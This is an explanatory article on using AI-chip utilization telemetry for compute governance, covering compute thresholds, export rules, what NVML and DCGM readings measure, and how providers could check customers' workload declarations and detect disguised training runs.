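# Utilization Reports from AI Chips: Their Use in Compute Governance and the Privacy Limits on Collecting Them

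## AI chips and the rules that depend on how they are used

An AI chip is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used in modern artificial intelligence. While running, it also measures how busy it is, how much power it draws and how full its memory is. Engineers use these readings to keep machines running well. Researchers in compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres it runs on, have proposed that a cloud provider, chip maker or regulator could also collect coarse summaries of the readings to check what a customer does with a large number of chips, or to decide which installations to inspect. Such a scheme has to work even if the people being monitored lie, and it must not expose their code, data or models.

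### Chips, clusters and the firms around them

The main kind of AI chip is the data-centre GPU, or graphics processing unit, which developed from chips that draw images on computer screens. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the current era of AI to that step. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so engineers use fast networking to link thousands of them into a cluster, a group of machines that can work together on one job. Clusters sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. By 2024, the data centres behind the most advanced models held tens of thousands of AI chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

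Compute attracts policymakers because it is physical. Chips can't be copied as easily as datasets or finished models, which are files. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and a big cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues add that compute is easy to quantify, which lets a law specify an amount of it.

Several parties are involved in how an AI chip is used. The chip maker, such as Nvidia, designs and sells the hardware. A data-centre operator runs the building. A cloud provider, often the same company as the operator, rents out time on the chips over the internet. The customer, typically a company that develops AI models or sells access to them, decides what the chips compute. The regulator writes rules for some or all of the others and wants to know whether they comply.

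Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, see the cloud provider as the natural go-between for regulators, much as banks are in preventing money laundering. Banks check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transfers. Cloud providers could do something similar for very large computing jobs, and they already hold much of the relevant information for billing and maintenance. Few providers have enough chips for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so a regulator would oversee far fewer firms than a banking supervisor does.

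The comparison is weaker when the AI developer and the computing provider are the same firm or closely tied. Some of the biggest AI developers own their data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with firms that do. Meta, for instance, supplies most of its own computing power. Heim and colleagues would put such firms under the same duties as any cloud provider, so that they can't avoid the rules by supplying themselves. But a regulator has less reason to trust a firm's report on its own chip use than a report from a provider with no stake in the job.

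### Training and inference

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. In its guidance to exporters, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimization algorithms evaluate the outputs and improve performance. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months on a single job. Inference for a popular product may need as many chips in total, but it runs as a stream of small, largely unrelated jobs.

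There are good reasons to regulate training and inference differently. A large training run produces a model with untested abilities, and a regulator that learns of the run early can ask for safety tests before the model is released. Once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to any number of places, which makes oversight harder. Inference is where a model helps or harms people, but many firms run inference every day, so a rule about it affects much more ordinary commerce.

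US export policy already depends in part on how AI chips are used. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a May 2025 BIS policy statement about companies that give others access to advanced chips. Such companies risked enforcement action if they knew, or had reason to know, that the chips would be used to train AI models for firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. A provider under that policy needs some idea of what its customers are doing, because the policy distinguishes training a model for a Chinese firm from hosting the firm's other workloads.

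The line between training and inference has become less clear. In much current training, a model produces many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, though it happens during a training run. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argued on these grounds that US export rules had fallen behind. The H20, a chip that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market, ran inference about 20% faster than the H100, which US rules barred from sale there. Anyone who writes a rule about training, or tries to detect training from outside, now has to decide whether this mixed work counts.

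### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of calculations above which a duty applies. Legislators use it as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the compute before anyone knows what the model can do.

The best-known American example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. These thresholds applied until the department set its own. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights, how the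 weights were protected, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

The order separately required owners of large clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The rule covered machines in one data centre that were connected by fast links and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below the maximum, and at 40% of it the same total would take 29 days. The owner could therefore complete a training run large enough to report within a month, but the cluster report would be the same if the machines had spent that month answering chatbot queries or sitting idle. The government would learn of the training run only if the developer declared it.

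President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Thresholds remain elsewhere, such as in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the American, European and British approaches and found that all of them relied on companies' self-reported compute figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every run the rules covered.

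Critics raise other objections to thresholds. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold is fixed while the compute behind frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a small specialized model can be dangerous even if it uses a fraction of the compute. Usage reports would not solve either problem, but they might make a declared compute figure harder to fake.

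### What a chip's location leaves open

Much of the effort to track AI chips has gone into locating them, because of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary that sent them on to China. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. A chip registry, or a device that confirms its own location, is a sensible response to such cases because the suspected offence is sending hardware where it is not allowed to go.

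Neither helps much when a chip is where it should be but its use is in doubt. The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, for example, deals with remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting capacity. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

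National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts to serve such companies above the limit, its operator must get authorization for chips it already has. A location check would not detect this change because the chips have not moved.

The rule also has an exception that depends entirely on the kind of work the chips do. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that no licence is required for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts based on people's past behaviour. A company that relies on the exception must report this to BIS. Neither a chip's serial number nor its coordinates can confirm the report, because it describes a workload.

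Usage data would not settle every question under this rule either. Power draw does not show who owns the customer, so identity checks and corporate records are still needed to determine whether it has a Chinese parent company. The licence limit applies to the capacity that a data centre makes available, not to how much of it the customer uses. Evidence about the chips' activity could matter most for the recommender exception.

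### Four levels of visibility

The table lists four levels of how much a verifier (whichever party is doing the checking) can see of a computing installation, from least to most revealing.

| Level | What the verifier learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | Which chips exist, who holds them and where they are | A registry entry for 2,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre |
| Utilization statistics | How hard the chips work, and for how long | Average power draw and memory use over a month |
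| Type of workload | What kind of job the chips run | Training, inference or a climate simulation |
| Content | What the job consists of | Code, training data, weights, users' prompts |

Executive Order 14110 required cluster owners to report only identity, location and capacity. A cloud provider usually has more information than that, because it knows which chips a customer has rented and can get basic technical data on how the hardware is running.

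For Heim and colleagues, the important distinction was between a workload's type and its content. They judged that providers could probably tell from non-confidential information whether a customer was training a large model or running inference at scale, and how much compute the job had used. But to confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, a provider in 2024 needed direct access to the customer's code and data. Few customers would accept that, and the objections to monitoring content go well beyond trade secrets.

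The boundary between utilization statistics and the type of workload is less clear. A verifier can learn the type from the customer or infer it from the statistics, and more detailed statistics make the inference easier. The detail that helps a verifier check a claim therefore also reveals more about the customer. This is the main argument for coarse reports, which give a few summary figures or a category without the underlying readings.

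### Two uses for coarse reports, and where the idea comes from

One proposed use of utilization reports is to check a customer's claims. If a company declares that its 2,000 rented chips serve a chatbot, the provider can check whether a monthly summary of how those chips behaved is compatible with the declaration. The other use is to choose whom to audit. A regulator with a handful of inspectors and hundreds of data centres could use the summaries to decide where to send the inspectors, as a tax office picks out returns that look odd. An error does less harm in this second use, because the inspectors have a chance to correct it before anyone faces a penalty.

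The idea comes from proposals made in 2023 and 2024. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested that a chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, should log limited information about its activity, alongside inspections and a record of who owns which chips. Those logs would hold snapshots of a model's weights, not utilization figures. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, rejected secret monitoring and proposed that the chip's user make claims that another party can verify, such as how much computation a training run used. Heim and colleagues came closest to coarse usage reports, since they started from data that cloud providers largely have already. They listed one open problem as how to classify workloads reliably when a customer is trying to evade detection.

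## What utilization statistics measure

To check a customer's claim or recognise a type of workload, a verifier has to know what the chip records. Nvidia's chips supply basic readings through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML) and more detailed ones through the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a tool for people who run large numbers of chips.

### The nine basic readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a monitor can recognise training from outside, using nine NVML readings collected once a second. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine. Collecting them does not measurably slow the job and needs no special set-up.

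| Reading | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | MB | How much of that memory is full |
| Power draw | W | Electricity going to the chip and its attached circuitry, such as memory |
| Temperature | °C | How hot the chip is |
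| SM clock | MHz | Speed of the arithmetic units |
| Memory clock | MHz | Speed of the memory |
| PCIe, sent | MB/s | Data going from the chip to the host computer and other devices |
| PCIe, received | MB/s | Data coming the other way |

Nvidia's reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the two utilization figures as shares of time over the most recent sample period, which lasts between a sixth of a second and a full second depending on the product. Neither figure is a share of the chip's capacity. Memory utilization is also easy to confuse with the amount of memory in use. A chip that holds a large model and is waiting for a question can have almost full memory but memory utilization near zero.

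The other readings also have limits, which Nvidia's *Device Queries* describes. On most chips from the Ampere generation onwards, the power figure is an average over one second. On the A100 and older chips, it is an instantaneous reading, so a monitor that checks once a second can miss a spike. The PCIe figure comes from counting bytes for 20 milliseconds. One reading a second covers only 2% of the time, so adding up a month of readings gives only an estimate of the data moved.

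Energy use is easier to total. Besides reporting power, chips since the Volta generation count the energy they have used since someone last reloaded the driver, the software that connects the chip to the operating system. The difference between two readings taken a month apart is the month's total consumption, as long as nobody reloaded the driver in between.

Some readings can be missing for innocent reasons. NVML gives no utilization rates for a GPU that its operator has partitioned among several users, and no PCIe figure inside a virtual machine that has a virtual share of a GPU. A large training run probably uses whole chips, so these gaps should mostly affect smaller customers.

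### The finer readings

A data-centre GPU contains a hundred or more streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of circuitry that can each run part of a program. The A100 has 108 and the H100 has 132. Each SM has general-purpose arithmetic units and tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single step. In each clock cycle, the tensor cores in one H100 SM can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose units can do 256 on 32-bit numbers. AI workloads consist largely of matrix multiplication, so nearly all of their arithmetic runs on the tensor cores.

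Nvidia's *Profiling* defines SM activity as the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the SMs. Threads, the individual strands of a program, count as active even while they wait for data from memory, so even SM activity does not measure arithmetic. According to Nvidia, a value of 0.8 or more is necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip.

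Tensor activity, the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working, is closer to what matters for a compute rule. A value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs used their tensor cores the whole time, or that all of them did so a fifth of the time.

DCGM has separate readings for arithmetic on 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit numbers outside the tensor cores. Heavy 64-bit work suggests a scientific simulation, since AI training rarely needs that much precision. DCGM also measures how busy the memory connection is (programs can reach at most about 80% in practice) and how much data crosses NVLink, the fast link between GPUs. NVLink traffic is informative because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results.

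DCGM takes one reading a second by default and can take one as often as every 100 milliseconds. Most values are averages over the interval. The values don't identify the program or line of code behind the activity. Access requires administrator rights on the host machine. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that a host with those rights can also reset, forge or suppress the counters.

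An honest developer can also leave gaps in this record. Engineers use a profiler to find out why a program is slow. The profiler may need the same counters as DCGM, so Nvidia tells engineers to pause DCGM's collection first. DCGM's profiling readings are then blank for every GPU that the monitoring process covers until someone resumes collection.

Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML itself has offered many of the finer readings. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, collected these readings every minute for four weeks from 208 H100s at a German university. SM utilization had a correlation of 0.95 with the chips' power draw, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary GPU utilization figure.

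### Why 100% utilization can mean very little work

A chip reaches 100% GPU utilization if any program runs on it for the whole sample period, even if the program uses little of the chip's capability. People quote and misread this figure more than any other, mistaking it for the share of the chip's capability in use.

A job that occupies only one of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) can still register as 100% utilization. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) demonstrated this in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* by running a program that only looped for 20 seconds on different numbers of an A100's 108 SMs. They then monitored 319 GPUs at Princeton for ten days in fall 2024, using SM activity instead, and found that half of the jobs averaged below 5%. Chemists and chemical engineers accounted for most of the GPU time there, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for companies that train large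 models, but it shows that a chip can be allocated to a job while doing little work.

Chips can show 100% utilization even when they are doing no useful work. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed job at Samsung SDS that was training a language model on 16 chips, each with its own share of the data. One chip ran out of data slightly early and moved on to saving the model, while the other fifteen waited for it to exchange results. The fifteen hung for three hours and showed 100% utilization throughout. An average over all 16 chips would have been 94%.

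Power draw revealed the problem. The team found that a B300 drew about 135 watts when idle, 190 when hung, 640 when mostly communicating with other chips, and 940 to 1,040 when computing steadily. These wattages apply only to that hardware and firmware. The order of the bands is more likely to hold on other hardware and firmware, and it makes power a better rough guide to real work than the utilization percentage.

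Finer counters can also be ambiguous, because *SM utilization* can refer to different counters in different tools. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) proposes eight measures in place of the single number that engineers usually quote. A rule that required companies to report "GPU utilization" without naming the counter would collect figures that nobody could compare.

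### Counting operations

The useful figure for compute accounting is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that a job achieves. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one of the arithmetic steps that compute thresholds count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines MFU as the operations per second that the model's calculations require, divided by the combined peak rate of all the chips.

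The peak rate follows from the chip's design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for the H100 by multiplying 132 streaming multiprocessors by 4,096 operations per cycle each and 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The achieved rate is harder for an outsider to get. MFU normally comes from the developer's own software, which calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of data it has processed. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia found that only about 20% of the workloads on a group of the company's internal clusters reported it. As a substitute that needs no knowledge of the model, they propose multiplying tensor activity by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. If the tensor cores are active in 50% of cycles and the clock runs at 90% of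 its maximum, the chip is achieving about 45% of its peak.

They compared this estimate with the developers' MFU on 608 training jobs. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but on individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the gap stayed under five points. This is encouraging for governance because thresholds target large jobs, though none of these developers had a reason to mislead anyone.

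With an achieved fraction in hand, the total is a simple product:

*operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × achieved fraction × time in seconds*

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of peak for 30 days. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, the cluster would take about 289 days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in the revoked US executive order. Forty per cent is within the 35–50% range that Pedersen and colleagues give as healthy, though their own clusters averaged about 20%.

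A verifier can calculate the maximum total number of operations without any utilization data. The customer in the example used 7.2 million chip-hours, a figure the provider already needs for billing. Running at full speed throughout, those chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so they could not have reached 10^26 that month, however well they were programmed. Heim and colleagues expected providers to use such billing records, among other data, for compute accounting.

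A utilization figure only lowers the ceiling on the job's compute, which matters if the threshold is below that ceiling. A limit of 10^26 is above it, so the bill alone is enough to show that the job stayed under the limit. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is below the ceiling, and the customer would cross it at an average of 38.6% of peak. A measured average of 15% would put the job well below the threshold, but an average of 37% would be inconclusive because the estimate can easily be off by a few percentage points.

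### What blurs the count

The calculation above uses one fixed peak rate, but a chip's peak rate depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. An H100's tensor cores peak at 494.5 trillion operations per second in a format called TF32, 989 trillion in 16-bit formats and 1,978 trillion in 8-bit ones. Tensor activity measures only whether the tensor cores are working, so a job that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform twice as many operations without changing the reading.

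A safe ceiling has to use the fastest format the chip supports. If the 10^15 in the example was a 16-bit rate and the chip can do 8-bit work twice as fast, the ceiling rises to 5.2 × 10^25 and the customer needs only about 19% of peak to cross the EU's threshold. The gap between formats is wider on newer chips. A GB200 is in theory eight times as fast with 4-bit numbers as in TF32, and Pedersen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about six on large matrices.

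Many training runs mix formats, so they need a blended peak. This is the total number of operations divided by the time they would take if each format ran at full speed. If an H100 does half its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, the blended peak is about 1,319 trillion operations per second. This is below the midpoint of the two rates because the slower 16-bit half takes two thirds of the time.

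Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect in a real run on 6,144 GB200s. When engineers temporarily switched from mixed formats to 16-bit alone, the chips performed about as many operations per second as before, but the fraction of peak they achieved rose because the peak was lower. Anyone who multiplied the new fraction by the old peak would have wrongly concluded that the customer was computing more.

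Sparsity causes a different problem. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only some of the model's components. The operation count should therefore depend on the number of parameters (weights) active for each token, not on the model's total parameter count.

Developers can miscount operations even when they have no reason to cheat. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54%, which appeared to be among the highest on Nvidia's clusters, but the hardware counters indicated 26%. The developer's software had assumed that the model's experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, when the model first compressed those lists to 512. Fixing the mistake lowered the reported MFU to 18%, which means the original operation count was about three times too high. If a verifier finds a gap of that size between a declared total and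 the hardware readings, the cause may be a bug rather than deception.

Hardware counters include calculations that are repeated to save memory, but MFU leaves them out because it counts only the operations that the model requires. A training step has a forward pass, in which the model produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) follows the usual rule that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the whole step takes as many as three forward passes. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Doing this for the entire model raises the total from three forward passes to about four.

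Kim and colleagues measured how recomputation affects running time. Their cluster processed 33,000 tokens a second with recomputation and 53,000 without it. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same data and differ by a factor of 1.6 in chip-hours. Padding has a smaller effect. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill the last blocks with zeros, which adds 2–3% to the work on average for large matrices with well-chosen dimensions, and more for small or awkwardly sized ones. A legal threshold in operations needs to state whether recomputed and padded work counts, or two honest parties can arrive at totals that differ by a third.

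### From one reading a second to a single category

Reading the nine basic signals once a second yields 777,600 numbers a day from one chip and nearly 7.8 billion from a cluster of 10,000 chips. The Princeton team took a larger set of readings every 100 milliseconds and stored about 1.5 gigabytes a day for each server. Nobody would send all of this data to a regulator, and the table shows how quickly the volume shrinks.

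| Form of the data | Numbers per chip in 30 days | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| One reading a second | 23,328,000 | Bursts, pauses and repeating patterns within a job |
| Hourly averages | 6,480 | Daily cycles, and when long jobs start and stop |
| Monthly totals or averages | 9 | The overall level of use |
| A single category | 1 | A label such as "mostly inference" |

Compute accounting loses very little by using the coarser forms, because the formula needs only the average achieved fraction over the whole period. A monthly average of the right counter is as good as millions of separate readings if the number format stays the same. The monitor must still take frequent readings to compute that average. Each reading of DCGM's tensor counter covers at most 30 seconds, so a monitor that checked it once an hour would miss most of the activity. Pedersen and colleagues found that sampling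 the clock speed every 30 seconds introduced an error of less than a quarter of a percentage point over a 50-minute test.

Averaging makes it harder to recognise the type of workload, because it removes variation that contains much of the evidence. By Kim and colleagues' figures, a B300 that computes steadily for half an hour and then sits idle for half an hour averages about 560 watts over the hour. A B300 that is short of data for the whole hour, because the rest of the system can't supply it fast enough, draws about 575 watts. Second-by-second readings would clearly distinguish the two cases, but the hourly averages are almost the same. Averaging over many chips also hides differences, as the 94% average for the hung Samsung cluster shows.

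A report that gives only a category, such as training or inference, reveals the least to its recipient, but a person or a program has to choose that category. A person could apply a written rule, or a classifier could use what it has learned from examples of training and inference. Either one needs more detailed data than the category contains, and the recipient can't check the category without that data.

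A coarse report can therefore be built from very detailed data. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia (2026) announced in May, has a dashboard that shows GPU and memory utilization aggregated across a customer's entire fleet. To produce it, software on each server streams the chips' telemetry to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

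## Checking a customer's claims against usage data

A provider can learn more from usage data if the customer has already declared what its chips are for. The provider can then test whether the data is consistent with the declaration, which is called corroboration. If a customer declares that its chips stood idle in March, but the provider's records show an average draw of 600 watts each, either the declaration or the records are wrong. A draw of 600 watts would be consistent with a declared chatbot service but wouldn't confirm it, because a training run or a climate simulation could draw the same amount.

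A match is therefore weaker evidence than a mismatch, and it is far from proof. Checking a customer's claim is still easier than working out from the readings alone what kind of job is running, which the verifier must do if the customer declares nothing.

An accurate declaration can also be incomplete. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking that a declared workload is accurate from checking that no undeclared workloads ran on the same cluster. For the second check, they would total the operations or chip-hours and see whether the declared uses account for nearly all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats compliance as a separate question, since a company can truthfully declare a training run that the rules forbid.

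Checking claims against usage data is also useful outside safety rules. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that anyone who gives researchers publicly funded computing time needs some assurance that the researchers use it for the stated purpose.

### The provider as intermediary

In the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024, the customer tells its cloud provider how much compute it used and for what. The provider compares this with its own records and flags inconsistencies for investigation. It can ask the customer for an explanation, and it contacts the regulator only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Spot checks might be enough for low-risk work, but riskier work might need continuous monitoring.

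To prepare, the provider has to list the hardware set-ups it sells that are large enough to train a frontier model, of which there may be only a few, and record how known workloads behave on each. When a customer asks for one of these set-ups, the provider verifies the customer's identity, collects a declaration and compares it automatically with the readings. Staff follow up when the result is uncertain.

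Checking claims against usage data works well for developers that rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so other companies hold many of the records a verifier would want.

Heim and colleagues rated four kinds of check by how feasible they were in 2024.

| Check | Rating in 2024 |
|---|---|
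| Who the customer is | Likely feasible, with a rigorous process for large customers |
| Type of workload | Likely feasible for large-scale training and inference |
| Amount of compute | Feasible, by several methods |
| Details such as the training data or the safety tests run | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data |

The ratings for identity and compute are still accurate. Ansari considers identity checks straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate between providers. He rates billing records as usable now but thinks dedicated on-chip meters still need research and development.

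The evidence on workload type has changed more. Heim and colleagues had no evidence on customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari have since tested classifiers on disguised workloads, and so have Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Detection stayed high against most disguises and fell sharply against a few.

Detailed checks remain the hardest, because contracts keep providers from seeing customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that secure areas inside the chip would let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed how to do this across many chips at once as an open research question.

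### Twenty small models or one large one

Heim and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a customer who claims to have used its computing for several smaller models. A single larger model would have faced stricter rules. An example with made-up numbers shows which records could contradict the customer's claim.

Suppose the customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 34% of their 16-bit peak. The compute-accounting formula gives a total of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just enough to train one model above the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order. The customer declares that it trained twenty models at the same time, each on 2,000 chips. Each model would then have used about 5.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

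| Figure | If it was one model | If it was twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours on the bill | 86.4 million | 86.4 million |
| Average share of peak | 34% | 34% |
| Total operations | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Energy used | About the same | About the same |
| Traffic between the groups of 2,000 chips | Heavy and regular | Little or none |
| Brief pauses to exchange results | In step across all 40,000 chips | In step only within each group |

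A monthly report of chip-hours, utilization and energy could look the same whether the customer trained twenty unrelated models, as it claims, or one model across twenty groups of chips, but network traffic could reveal the difference. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) explains that when chips train copies of one model on different data, they normally exchange updates about as large as the model itself after each batch. For a model with 500 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, each update is about a terabyte. Training twenty unrelated models would not require anything like that much traffic between groups.

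Second-by-second readings might also reveal whether all the chips pause together, but hourly averages would hide it.

The customer could instead have made a claim that is harder to test, such as that it trained the twenty models one after another, using all 40,000 chips for four and a half days each. The provider should then expect heavy traffic across the whole cluster, but a single long run with nineteen interruptions would look much the same. In a single run, each job would start from the weights that the previous one produced, and to establish whether that happened, someone has to look at the weights or trust the customer's account of them. The provider might notice a job loading a very large file when it starts, but developers often have good reasons to start from an existing model.

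In some cases the bill alone is enough to support the customer's claim. If the customer had rented 4,000 chips instead of 40,000, the chips could not have reached 10^26 operations in 90 days, even at their peak 8-bit speed.

Chip counts and hours are also the hardest records for a customer to falsify, because the provider makes them itself. Heim and colleagues think that customers could alter their power draw or network traffic, but that this would often make their workloads substantially less efficient.

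### How much work a power reading can hide

Power is the most obvious figure to check against a declared amount of compute, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work could go unnoticed. Its assumptions favor the verifier, who has a perfect meter outside the chip that the operator can't touch and is certain that the declared work ran.

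The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip keeps them and the voltage it runs at. The operator controls all of these, and the meter registers none of them. A verifier who wants to avoid accusing honest operators must accept any total up to the most that the declared work could have used. A cheat runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on something else:

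*hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation*

Overhead here means everything besides the arithmetic, such as idle power and cooling. A customer who declares more work can hide more undeclared work, because the uncertainty applies to every declared operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes half of the period in a 16-bit format, a cheating customer can fill the other half with 8-bit work, which an A100 does twice as fast. The hidden work can then include as many operations as the chip could have done in 16-bit over the whole period.

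Using measurements from A100s, Kimpson and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, a customer could hide compute equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared format. That estimate is cautious because it gives every unknown the value that most helps the cheat, and a real schedule may not achieve all those values at once. But they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity without changing total energy, so total energy alone is weak evidence of how much compute a customer used.

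The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and measure what it costs. With the most help they considered, hidden work fell to 0.059 of capacity. That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a big cluster is still a lot of computing. For the 40,000 H100s above, it would be about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough for a complete training run above the EU's threshold. (The fraction comes from A100s, so this is only an illustration.)

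### Comparing a chip with a recording of its permitted work

Total energy use doesn't show how power draw changed over time. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed a check that uses these changes. The verifier gets temporary access to the operator's hardware, records how it behaves during permitted work, and later looks for deviations from that record. An operator hiding training then has to make it look like a particular declared job, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

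Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200. He clamped a current probe to the chip's auxiliary power supply and took about 200,000 samples a second over 23.4 hours of idling, training, inference and non-AI work. The declared work was idling plus the two stages of inference: prefill, in which a language model reads the prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer.

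The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways. In time-sharing, training and inference took turns. In co-location, training ran as a second process alongside inference and used the leftover capacity. The other three methods were varying the timing of the training steps, adding padding and lowering the chip's power limit.

Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of how the current varied in each. He then fitted an isolation forest to just under an hour of declared work, with no examples of training. An isolation forest is a statistical model that splits data at random points and gives a high score to whatever it can separate from the rest in a few splits. He set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows in a separate recording of declared work exceeded.

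The model flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of windows in each of the other disguises. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings kept aside for testing. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. The day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden in inference by time-sharing, the shortest about five seconds long. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

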